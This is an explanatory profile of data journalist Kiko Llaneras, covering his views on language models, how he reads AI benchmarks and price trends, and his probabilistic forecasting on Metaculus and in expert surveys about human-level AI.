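# Kiko Llaneras on AI progress, language models and forecasting

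## Who Kiko Llaneras is and how he works

Kiko Llaneras is a Spanish engineer turned data journalist. He leads the data and graphics team at El País, one of Spain's largest newspapers, and writes a weekly newsletter for its subscribers. In both the paper and the newsletter, he covers subjects such as elections, pandemics and football, and since at least 2023 he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI). He has technical training, but his own research was in another field. He learns about AI by reading and talking to specialists, then explains what he finds to a general audience.

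### From bacteria to El País

Llaneras took his doctorate in industrial automation and electronics at the Polytechnic University of Valencia and later lectured at the University of Girona. His research applied mathematical models to computational biology and biotechnology, according to *Kiko Llaneras*, a profile by the Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano. Arias (2024) reports in *Kiko Llaneras, periodista de datos (El País)* that he spent about a decade studying bacteria. Such work usually means writing equations for how a cell takes in nutrients and grows, then judging how far a limited set of measurements supports them. It is quite different from training neural networks, but it gives a researcher good practice in doubting models.

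He moved into journalism through several Spanish outlets. He co-founded Politikon, a political analysis site, helped launch the newspaper El Español, and wrote for the cultural magazine Jot Down for years. He has written for El País since 2016. In March 2024 he was a section head within its data team, and he now runs both data and graphics.

The newsletter carries explanations, charts and predictions. It had 35,000 subscribers in March 2024, about 10% of the people who paid to read El País. By 2026 it had more than 42,000, according to *Kiko Llaneras*, a profile on the website of the start-up conference South Summit. South Summit calls these people readers, while Arias calls them recipients, which is probably the safer word because not everyone opens every email. The newsletter won the Vicente Verdú Prize, an award for innovative journalism, in 2024.

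### His texts on AI, and two terms

Llaneras sets out his views on AI at some length, and in his own name, in two texts. *Por una mirada híbrida* (Llaneras, 2023) gives seven reasons for combining the sciences and the humanities, and was prompted by the new AI systems. The magazine Letras Libres printed it in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second text is his March 2024 interview with Félix Arias, which covers data analysis, forecasting and the uses of AI in a newsroom. Two El País articles on AI are weaker evidence of his views because their byline is uncertain.

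The interview also needs some care. Arias is deputy director of the master's degree in journalism innovation at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, and the interview appeared on its blog. He plainly admires Llaneras, whom he calls one of the most analytical minds at the paper, and he asks for explanations but hardly ever presses an objection. The answers also look edited. At one point Llaneras refers to "the author" in the third person when talking about his own practice. The ideas are presumably his, but readers shouldn't rely too much on any single phrase. Both texts are old for this field, so any remark about what AI can or cannot do describes 2023 or early 2024.

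A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in an introductory chapter for the Spanish research foundation Funcas, credits large language models with a paradigm change in natural language processing, the branch of AI that tries to make programs understand and produce human language. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models.

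### *Piensa claro*

Llaneras explains much of his approach in his book *Piensa claro: Ocho reglas para descifrar el mundo*, which the publisher Debate released in 2022. The English edition, *Think Clearly: Eight Simple Rules to Succeed in the Data Age*, came out on 23 January 2025 (Penguin, 2025). Korean, German, Chinese and Japanese translations are under way.

*Think Clearly* is a book of practical advice for people who have to make sense of numbers without being statisticians. On its *Think Clearly* page, Penguin, the British publisher, gives choosing a child's school as a typical problem and says the book explains what caused the Chernobyl disaster, how Barack Obama made decisions and still slept well, and why so many footballers have birthdays in January. According to the Spanish blurb on LoveReading's *Kiko Llaneras* page, a quantitative view is often counterintuitive. Four of the book's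 themes bear on AI: complexity, numbers, chance, and prediction under uncertainty.

Llaneras puts complexity first when he describes his work. When Arias asked him about good practice in analysis, he said that things happen for many reasons at once and that data are the means of separating those reasons. The Chernobyl accident, for example, is usually attributed to both a flawed reactor design and the conduct of the people running a test that night, so an explanation with only one of the two would mislead. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. If firms hire fewer junior programmers in the years after ChatGPT, the cause could be the software, more expensive credit, a correction after a hiring boom, or a combination. A hiring chart with ChatGPT's launch date marked on it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

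In the 2023 essay, Llaneras repeats his advice to get used to handling figures, by which he means sums on a napkin or a few formulas dragged across a spreadsheet, not differential equations. He thinks people from the humanities overestimate the difficulty of the mathematics that is useful day to day. For example, if his newsletter's 35,000 subscribers were 10% of El País's paying readership, the newspaper had about 350,000 paying readers in early 2024. Simple arithmetic also helps with benchmarks. A model that moves from 80 correct answers in 100 to 90 has improved its score by an eighth, which sounds minor, but it has also halved its mistakes. Both descriptions are correct, and a reader who can do the sum will notice which one a company chose to advertise.

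The footballers are an example of chance. Sports researchers usually explain why so many are born early in the year by the way youth football groups children by calendar year of birth. A boy born in January can be almost a year older than a teammate born in December, and at nine that makes him taller and faster. Coaches pick him, so he gets more training and plays more matches, and by eighteen the advantage he got from his birth date looks like talent.

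Luck also affects test scores. Suppose a language model would answer 70% of a very large pool of questions correctly. If it is tested on 100 of them drawn at random, the standard error of its score is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. The same model will therefore score between 61% and 79% about 19 times out of 20. A three-point lead over a rival on a test that short is weak evidence that the leader is better. Headlines about AI rankings often rest on gaps of about that size, and I expect a journalist with Llaneras's training to be most useful here.

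Llaneras thinks prediction is difficult but possible, and that an honest prediction includes a probability. He prefers to give a party's chance of winning a majority rather than an exact number of seats, as a traditional poll report would. He also makes a yearly list of predictions, each with a probability.

### Analysis first, and doubt in plain view

Llaneras considers analysis the core of his job and the hardest part of it. He takes a specific question, works out what the data can and cannot show about it, and makes the chart afterwards. People tend to ask him where the data came from or how he made the graphic, which he thinks confuses the work with the finished product. His emphasis on analysis is useful in AI coverage, where it is easy to draw a steep curve but takes far longer to establish what the vertical axis measures.

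Llaneras told Arias that his team at El País is somewhat sceptical of easy answers and obvious explanations, and so goes looking for data. The team uses the scientific method as its guide. He sees time as the main difference between a university and a newspaper, since a researcher can spend a year on a question that a journalist has to answer by Friday. He therefore thinks journalists should treat their answers as incomplete and provisional, and tell readers so.

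The team says what it has looked into and what it has not. It explains its sources and methods so that outsiders can check the work even when nobody could reproduce it in full. It also keeps words such as "podría" (might) and "quizás" (perhaps) in the text, though editors often fear that they put readers off. Llaneras thinks readers tolerate uncertainty well and that journalists underestimate them, but he offers no evidence beyond his own experience. The growth of the newsletter fits his view, but people may subscribe for other reasons.

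Llaneras is still willing to make judgements. He defends articles in which journalists draw conclusions in their own voice, provided that data support the conclusions and the journalists sign their names to them. Newspapers used to leave analysis to outside experts, he says, which made the journalist seem absent even though the journalist chose whom to quote. Llaneras would rather have that choice in the open. I find this persuasive, and it matters for AI in particular, where a reporter can create almost any mood by choosing which two researchers to call. But when journalists draw their own conclusions, the analysis depends more on how well they understand the subject.

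### Writing for himself, two weeks ago

Llaneras's best-known working rule is to write for the person he was two weeks earlier, before he began reading about the subject. In those two weeks he reads, investigates and talks to experts, and what he learns becomes his material. Whatever surprised him probably deserves a prominent place, because it is likely to surprise the reader too.

This is a good method of explanation, because someone who has recently learned about language models still remembers which words were obscure, which a person with ten years in the field has forgotten. The method also sets the tone. Llaneras describes his relationship with the reader as horizontal and welcomes that this makes his voice less authoritative, since, as he says, two weeks of study do not make him an expert.

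The admission is to his credit, but it also shows the limit of his method, which helps him to be clear but does little to help him to be right. Two weeks is enough to learn a field's vocabulary and best-known results, but seldom enough to learn which of those results specialists no longer believe. His hedges don't fully solve this, because a writer can only hedge where he has doubts, and a newcomer may state flatly something an expert would have questioned.

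Surprise is an unreliable guide for a similar reason. A finding can surprise a newcomer because it is new and important, because people in the field have known it for years but the newcomer hasn't, or because it is wrong. Wrong findings are a real danger in AI because companies announce their own models' results and have every incentive to surprise people.

However, Llaneras's doctorate and years of modelling give him some background for reading papers that contain equations. He kept returning to AI over more than a year, so "two weeks" probably understates what he knew by 2024. He also consults people who know more than he does and credits them. In the essay, for example, he attributes the idea that AI could take over tasks that now require programming to Carmen Torrijos, a computational linguist at the communications company Prodigioso Volcán.

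I am less sure that his modest tone has the effect he hopes for. He calls himself a fellow learner, but he is also the head of data at a national newspaper, and many subscribers will take his word on a technical point however gently he puts it. The other half of his method, giving sources that readers can check, protects them better, but he does not always do it. He opens the same essay with a striking forecast about human-level AI and identifies the source only as "a recent study" that surveyed hundreds of experts.

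## How he explains language models and measures their progress

In his February 2023 essay, Llaneras explained language models mostly by contrasting them with the cold calculating machine of popular imagination and with programs that follow rigid "if A then B" rules. He called the new systems more organic, imperfect and biased, and added "creative" with a question mark. He wrote that they understood orders much better than Siri or Alexa and could answer a question, summarise a text or correct a block of code. He thought expectations were probably inflated but had no doubt that the technology would have consequences.

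Most of this has held up. A programmer who writes tax software decides every rule and can point to the line that produced a result, but nobody writes the rules of a language model. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, or weights, which training adjusts little by little, and engineers still find it hard to say which of them produced a particular answer. It is fair to call that "organic". The same process makes models "biased". If the training text puts "she" after "nurse" more often than "he", the model learns that habit along with the grammar. The contrast with calculators is looser, because a language model also does nothing but arithmetic, but Llaneras is right about how it behaves. The same question could get two different answers, and a model of 2023 could write a decent sonnet and then get a long multiplication wrong.

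### Prediction first, reinforcement later

Llaneras gets one technical detail wrong in the essay when he writes that language models learn by reinforcement, which he describes as learning a bit haphazardly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This is hardly haphazard, since every token in the text supplies an exact correction. The program reads a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the token that actually came next. If the passage is "The capital of Spain is" and the program gives "Madrid" 20%, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 90% it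 would be about 0.1. The procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Developers use reinforcement after they have trained a model to predict text. At that point the model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce three more, as if it were continuing an exam paper. So developers ask people to compare its replies, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use the second model's scores to reward the first. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT and described the method prominently in its announcement, which may be where the slip came from. Since late 2024 companies have also relied heavily on reinforcement with mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer, so his phrase is less wrong today than when he wrote it.

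His main point still holds after the correction, because nobody writes the rules at either stage. The order of the stages helps explain why a chatbot can be fluent and still be wrong, since training it to predict text rewards likely sentences, which can be false.

### What happened to the six-fingered hand

Llaneras took his examples of imperfection from image generators. He wrote that they could not count and painted hands with six fingers, though they chose colours, textures and styles with more harmony and taste than he did. The best-known generators of the time, such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, worked differently from language models. They started from random noise and removed it step by step, guided by the user's words. But they also learned from examples. Hands in photographs are often small, bent or half hidden, so a program can learn that fingers sit beside other fingers without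 learning firmly that there are five.

Extra fingers soon stopped being a reliable sign of a fake. Midjourney's version 5, released in March 2023, a month after the essay, drew hands correctly far more often. Counting improved more slowly. When OpenAI added a new image generator to GPT-4o in March 2025, it claimed that the system could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Llaneras had mentioned these failures in passing and never claimed they were permanent, so the improvements don't weaken his argument, though lists of current failures are usually the first part of an AI explainer to go out of date.

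In *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?*, Llaneras (2026) recalls a map of opinions he drew in 2024, with one axis for how far AI would advance and another for whether it would do good or harm. He put himself clearly on the "wow" side of the first axis. By September 2026 he found it hard not to believe that AI is powerful. The article's subheading presents machine intelligence and its dangers as emerging from the same place. This is close to the "organic" picture of 2023, because in both, abilities arise from training without anyone programming them in.

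### Why neural networks succeeded when they did

El País has also published an article explaining where these abilities came from. Briefly's digest of it, *How does artificial intelligence think?*, names no author, so its views are attributed here to the newspaper, not to Llaneras. According to the headline, the big surprise is that AI "intuits". The article is about neural networks, programs built from many simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with training. After some seventy years of AI research, this one technique now handles language, writes code, predicts hurricanes, wins at the board game Go and drives cars. El País compares it to a master key that opens every door at once, and asks why this happened so suddenly.

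Llaneras attributes AI progress to the convergence of algorithms, computing power and data, and he links each to a person. Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks long after his colleagues had given up. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, kept improving chips that do many calculations in parallel, far beyond what video games needed. Fei-Fei Li risked her career to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that seemed absurdly large.

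The three came together in 2012 in AlexNet, an image-recognition program that Hinton built with two of his students in Toronto. They trained it on about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, using two Nvidia graphics cards made for gamers. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for about 15% of pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

History partly supports this explanation. Researchers had the central training algorithm in the 1980s and could use it to read handwritten digits, but neural networks did not take over the field for another two decades, as one would expect if the other two ingredients were missing. The explanation works less well for language models, which took off ten years after AlexNet. They also needed the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, which processes all the words of a passage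 in parallel and so makes good use of many chips. And they needed text from the web, which requires no labelling because the next word serves as the label. The transformer could count as an algorithm and web text as data, but then the three headings are so broad that almost any advance in computing would fit them.

The portraits also arguably understate the role of chance. They focus on three winners and leave out other researchers who bet just as stubbornly on ideas that failed, which makes persistence look like a better guide to success than it was at the time.

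### GPQA and saturation

Llaneras co-wrote the other El País article whose authorship was in doubt, *Charts that explain the rise of artificial intelligence* (Llaneras, Montalvo and Casse, 2026). Because he shares the byline, the article is better evidence of how his newspaper team measures AI than of his personal opinions. The Spanish original, *Los gráficos para entender el despegue de la inteligencia artificial* (El País, 2026), appeared on 23 August, and the English version followed six days later. The article begins with the performance of the models and then charts adoption, investment and public attitudes.

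Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In 2023 the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 36%. People with PhDs score roughly 65% in their own fields, and the best models now score close to 95%.

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Subtracting 25 from a score and dividing by 75, the gap between guessing and a perfect score, shows how much better the score is than guessing.

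| | GPQA score | Share of the distance from guessing to perfect | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 36% | 15% | 64 |
| PhD holders in their own fields | about 65% | 53% | 35 |
| Best models (August 2026) | about 95% | 93% | 5 |

The adjustment makes the rise steeper. GPT-4 had covered little more than a quarter of the distance from guessing to the experts' level, though its raw score makes it look more than halfway there. In three years, the best models went from scoring slightly better than chance to having about a seventh of the experts' error rate.

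David Rein and colleagues wanted GPQA to contain questions that people couldn't answer with a search engine. Skilled people from other fields got only about 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question on average. Experts got 65% on this wider collection, but AI companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Rein's team chose partly because experts had answered them correctly. A fair human score on Diamond should therefore be higher than 65%, and PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 got about 70%. The best models score well above both figures, and they answer questions in all three sciences, whereas each expert answered in only one.

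Scores near 95% bring a different problem, saturation, in which models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer shows progress. On 198 questions, a model with 95% gets about ten wrong. Scores of 94% and 96% differ by only about four questions, and each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Some answers marked wrong may be right, because difficult tests tend to contain a few questions with a faulty official answer. A curve that flattens near the top therefore doesn't show whether the models have stopped improving. Llaneras and colleagues tell readers that the best scores are pushing GPQA to its limits as a measure of progress, a warning that coverage of record scores often omits.

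They add that the same pattern has appeared in coding and mathematics, and that this is why researchers keep making new tests. They mention ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles in 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76%, and more with more computing power. The organisers released a harder version in March 2025, and the leading models at first scored in the low single digits.

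According to the article, AI systems have repeatedly learned to solve new tests eventually. The record supports this, and it is strong evidence of progress, since each test began as a list of things that models could not do. But the results also reflect a selection effect: designers choose problems that current models fail, so scores on a new test almost have to start low, and any notable change will be a rise. The rising scores show that models keep overcoming the weaknesses people think to test, but not how many weaknesses remain untested.

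### Comparing countries

The article compares countries using a single index that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, builds from many benchmarks. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised the article, the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162; the best Chinese model, from Moonshot AI, scores 157; and Mistral, the French company that represents Europe, scores 143. According to the article, the United States had reached the Chinese level a few months earlier.

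Epoch's method is similar to the one examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The index still works when an easy benchmark saturates, because harder ones still separate the best models.

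The scale has no natural zero, however, so one cannot divide 157 by 162 and conclude that China is at 97% of the American level. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and they are easier to understand as time. Epoch set the scale so that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 150. If the leading score rose from 150 to 162 in a year, it gained about a point a month. At that rate, the Chinese gap of five points equals about five months, and the European gap of 19 points equals more than a year and a half. Llaneras recommends this kind of rough arithmetic, and the result agrees with the article's "few months". The comparison covers only the best model from each place, not the countries' whole AI industries.

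Neither GPQA nor the index settles how well a model would do in a job. A multiple-choice question is already framed and has one right answer, while much of a researcher's job is deciding what to ask and noticing when a first draft is poor. The charts are good evidence of fast progress on well-defined problems, but they don't show how fast models are improving at the less defined parts of a job. A reader who sees "doctoral-level" beside a score of 95% could easily assume that they do.

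### What a 200-fold price fall means

The article's most dramatic figure is the fall in cost. According to TechFeed, a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words of English, cost about $20 through the first ChatGPT interface for programmers. Two years later, Meta's Llama, a model that anyone can download, offered similar performance for 10 cents, 200 times less.

The size of the price drop depends heavily on the starting price. OpenAI charged $20 for its most capable GPT-3.5 model in late 2022. When it opened an interface to the ChatGPT model in March 2023, it charged $2. The fall from $2 to 10 cents is 20-fold, which is still remarkable but a tenth of the 200-fold fall from $20.

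A 200-fold fall over two years is about 14-fold a year, because 14 times 14 is 196. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate, as reported by TechFeed, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. The 14-fold rate is near the bottom of that range, so it is ordinary for this field, and the article's example is fair if $20 is the right starting figure.

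A 1,000-fold fall takes three years at the slow end of the range and one year at the fast end. A journalist could use accurate numbers to astonish readers, by quoting only the fast end, or to calm them, by starting from the $2 price. It is safer to quote the whole range, with a single case as an illustration.

The whole range tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, but most people move to better models as they appear, so it does not describe what users pay. Many newer models also write out long reasoning before they answer, so a job can use many more tokens than it did in 2023, and the bill falls more slowly than the price per token. "Similar performance" here means a similar benchmark score, and a cheap model that matches an older one on a test may not match it in office work.

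## How he makes forecasts and reports those of experts

Llaneras has worked on election forecasts since 2012. He told Arias that he and his colleagues started with traditional polls and moved on to models that turn polls into probabilities. Such a model usually starts with an average of recent polls. The modeller checks how far polls missed in past elections, then has a computer simulate the coming election thousands of times, adding a random error of about that size each time. A party's chance of a majority is the share of simulations in which it gets one.

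Suppose a party leads its rival by three points, and past errors in such leads have had a standard deviation of four points. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 77% chance that the party is really ahead. Someone who reads only about the three-point lead misses the roughly 23% chance that it isn't. Llaneras calls this the false certainty of polls, though he concedes that a probability can sound like a way of saying nothing. He says his election and sports forecasts have gone well, but he gives no scores for them.

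More recently he has also put numbers on his own judgement, for questions that no model covers. Most forecasts about AI also rest on judgement. An election modeller can measure decades of polling errors, but human-level AI has never arrived, so nobody can measure how far off forecasts of its date usually are. A 77% from judgement looks the same as one from a model, but readers need a record of past forecasts to know how far to trust it.

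### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Llaneras builds that record with his yearly list. He invites readers to compare their own expectations with his probabilities, and at the end of the year he reviews the list and admits his mistakes. He does this because he thinks vague forecasts are too easy to defend. A pundit who never gives a probability can lean one way on a presidential election in March and the other way in June, and later claim to have predicted the result.

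AI predictions are also easier to grade when they are precise. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades public predictions one by one, includes a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, by the end of the year. The best score was 37.2%, so the forecast was graded "false". A looser prediction of a serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, was graded only "likely false". Even the exam forecast lacked a probability, which Llaneras asks for. Its 75% was a test score, so readers could not tell whether the forecaster was nearly certain or just hopeful.

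Llaneras talks about reviewing hits and misses, but probabilities don't divide neatly into those categories. If one person gives an event a 55% chance, another gives it 95%, and it happens, both have a hit. Llaneras names no scoring formula in the interview, but the Brier score, a standard rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, distinguishes the two forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Here the 55% forecast scores about 0.2 and the 95% forecast scores 0.0025. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

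The rule also removes the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster may believe that an event has a 70% chance but want to sound bolder. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, which is worse. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 she added to her probability, and understating her belief by 0.2 would worsen her expected score by the same amount.

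### What eight results can show

Llaneras has written questions about events in 2025 for Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events and are scored on their accuracy. Metaculus' *Kiko Llaneras Tournament* had 35 questions. The table gives the crowd's forecasts for eight of them early in the tournament. These forecasts don't show what Llaneras himself expected.

| Question | Crowd's forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
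|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces GPT-5 in 2025 | 98% | Yes | under 0.001 |
| Pedro Sánchez still Spain's prime minister at the end of 2025 | 97% | Yes | 0.001 |
| Average global wealth per adult rises in 2024 | 95% | Yes | 0.003 |
| World's five largest companies all in technology at the end of 2025 | 90% | Yes | 0.010 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski wins Poland's presidency | 80% | No | 0.640 |
| 2025 is the warmest year on record | 75% | No | 0.563 |
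| Bluesky reaches 100 million users in 2025 | 16% | No | 0.026 |
| Liverpool win the 2025 Champions League | 14% | No | 0.020 |

The average is about 0.16, clearly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Two questions account for 95% of the total. The crowd gave Trzaskowski an 80% chance of winning in Poland. Such a forecast should miss one time in five, so his loss, with about 49% of the vote, doesn't show that it was wrong. If all eight probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, the less likely outcome would still have occurred on two or more of the questions about a quarter of the time.

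Many results together can show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance should occur. Ten such forecasts are a weak test, because a perfectly calibrated person would still see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time. With 100 forecasts, the standard error is four percentage points, so 60 successes would be strong evidence of poor calibration. A journalist who publishes a few dozen predictions a year, spread over many different probabilities, therefore needs several years of results before readers can judge his calibration with much confidence.

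Forecasts can also be well calibrated but useless. On Metaculus' *Questions by kikollan*, 13 of 24 questions ended in a yes. Someone who had answered 54% to every question would have had almost perfect calibration but told readers nothing about which outcomes were more likely. The Brier score penalizes such forecasts. That person would have averaged about 0.25, where 0 is perfect.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting that the sun will rise, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. Comparing forecasters on the same questions avoids this problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, for instance, cites average Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Llaneras's score alone would be weak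 evidence of his skill, because he chooses the questions, but his readers can make a similar comparison if they write down their own probabilities before the year begins.

### The case for prediction platforms

Llaneras joined Metaculus in April 2021 and has made at least 176 predictions there. In *2024 International Elections Hub*, Llaneras (2024) introduced a year-long series of questions by asking whether it was possible to predict elections everywhere. He promised to cover the crowd's forecasts in his newsletter, which brought Metaculus an audience, and in return he got forecasts for countries he could not have modelled alone.

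He compares these platforms to Wikipedia. People with different knowledge discuss a question, such as whether Ukraine would have a peace agreement before 2026, and each can move the forecast with new evidence. Some are amateurs and some are experts with inside information. He thinks the platforms proved useful during the war in Ukraine because they combined what their users knew and updated quickly, not because those users knew more than professional journalists. He thinks scoring makes people take the exercise seriously.

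Simple arithmetic supports pooling forecasts. Suppose one user gives an event 60% and another gives it 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores average 0.085, while the average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.585 and 0.5625. Pooling improves the score by 0.0225 in both cases, and the improvement grows with the disagreement. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so this calculation applies only roughly. Pooling doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, and people who follow AI may share errors because they tend to read the same company announcements.

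The choice of scoring rule matters most for unlikely events. If a disaster happens after one person gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.81 and 0.98. Their logarithmic penalties are 2.3 and 4.6, so the person who nearly ruled out the disaster is penalized twice as much. Metaculus ranks AI forecasters with a score based on logarithms, according to its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, much like the error that developers use to train language models.

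### How his AI questions turned out

Three of the 24 questions are about AI. Llaneras asked whether OpenAI would announce GPT-5 in 2025, whether Anthropic would announce Claude 4 that year, and whether a model would score above 85% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, before 2026. The answers were yes, yes and no.

The GPT-5 question was easy. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened on 27 February, two weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was months away. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The answer also depended on what OpenAI named its models. The company released a model on the day the question opened and called it GPT-4.5. If it had called that model GPT-5, the answer would have been yes with no change in the technology. The Claude 4 question has the same weakness.

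The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* was better, because it asked about a measurable ability and set a deadline. The crowd at one point gave it a 14% chance, which earns a Brier score of about 0.02. Forecasters cited a recent result of 49% as a reason to go higher, and a ban on tools and a probable error rate of 10% in the benchmark as reasons to go lower. If one official answer in ten is wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly may score only 90%, so a threshold of 85% leaves little room for real mistakes.

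Even a well-made question about AI benchmarks can fail to produce a result. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, a 2026 question with 143 forecasters, the platform settled three of the four parts and annulled the one on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so that part can't be used to measure the forecasters' accuracy. Researchers often correct, extend and replace AI benchmarks, whereas the rules of a Spanish election seldom change while people are forecasting it.

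Forecasters on these platforms can also look more far-sighted than they were. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) drew 1,229 forecasters, and their final median date, 14 August 2025, was only a week late. But the question opened in March 2023, and people could revise their answers until the end. The near miss is good evidence of the fast updating that Llaneras admires, but very weak evidence of what the crowd knew two years earlier, which matters more to anyone trying to plan.

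### The experts' date for human-level AI

In his February 2023 essay, Llaneras reported a much longer-range forecast. Researchers had asked hundreds of experts in what year the chance of AI with human-like intelligence would reach 50%. He wrote that half named a year before 2061 and 90% named one within a hundred years. He concluded that "we might see it".

His source was probably the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, ran it and received 738 replies from researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace's team put the 50% point at 2059, whereas Llaneras gave 2061, which is also the date implied by the team's 2016 survey, which put it 45 years away. But Llaneras called the study recent, and the dates may differ because he reported the median of individual dates, while the team fits a curve to each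 expert's probabilities and averages the curves.

Llaneras was right to write "might", because each expert named a year by which human-like AI was as likely as not to have arrived. The median of 2061 therefore doesn't mean that half of them expected it by then. An expert who named 2061 might also have seen a 10% chance of it arriving by 2030 and a 25% chance that it would still be missing in 2120. The 90% is the share of experts, not how sure they were. The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, since three who name 2059, 2061 and 2063 have the same median as three who name 2035, 2061 and 2200.

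"Human-like intelligence" was looser than the survey's definition. Grace's team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. Human-level AI often means something less demanding, such as AI that can match people at most tasks, and an expert could reasonably expect that many years earlier.

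Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. This time 2,778 researchers replied, and the 50% date was 2047. The paper gives the previous round's date as 2060, a slight revision of the figure first published, so the date had moved 13 years closer in a little over a year. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027.

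The team also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, down from 2164. Since occupations consist of tasks, this date should be close to the one for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. The change of wording made five times as much difference as a year of startling progress made to the date for tasks. This is a strong reason to distrust any single year, including the one Llaneras chose, and to quote the question along with the answer.

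Forecasting platforms have given earlier dates than the surveyed researchers. During 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's main question about general AI was in the early 2030s, about 15 years before the researchers' date. To count, a system must pass a long conversational test against expert judges, do well on academic and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car. The researchers were asked about a different target, outperforming workers at every task, and the Metaculus forecasters are people who choose to spend their spare time forecasting, often about AI. The gap therefore can't show which group is the better judge.

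Nobody can score either date yet, but shorter-term forecasts offer some evidence. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, was 88% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) were also too optimistic about mathematics, with a median of 65.7% compared with the 49% that people later cited on Llaneras's question.

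Epoch AI also found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 had forecast higher benchmark scores than the others. This made their forecasts less accurate on a test where the median was already too high. A group can be seven points too optimistic about one year and still be right about the decade, so this doesn't show that their long-range dates are wrong. But because the two beliefs are linked, a journalist can check the benchmark forecasts each December for early evidence, long before 2047.

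## What he says about AI's risks, benefits and effect on work

Llaneras stands between enthusiasm and alarm. In March 2024, he told Arias that attention to AI's dangers should not obscure its potential for new uses and benefits, a remark that gave the interview its headline. A year earlier, he had said that expectations of AI were probably inflated. In his September 2026 column, he describes his 2024 self as "moderately optimistic". He writes that the consensus has since moved towards "more power and more fear", but does not say how far he has moved with it.

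### The uses he hopes for

Llaneras told Arias that the challenge was to find good uses for a technology that was advancing quickly, and that many of those uses were still hard to imagine. His main example was a hypothetical program that would count the men and women visible in Google Street View images of different streets at different hours, a job too large for any newsroom to do by hand. The program could show where women were missing, which might point to a problem of safety or access.

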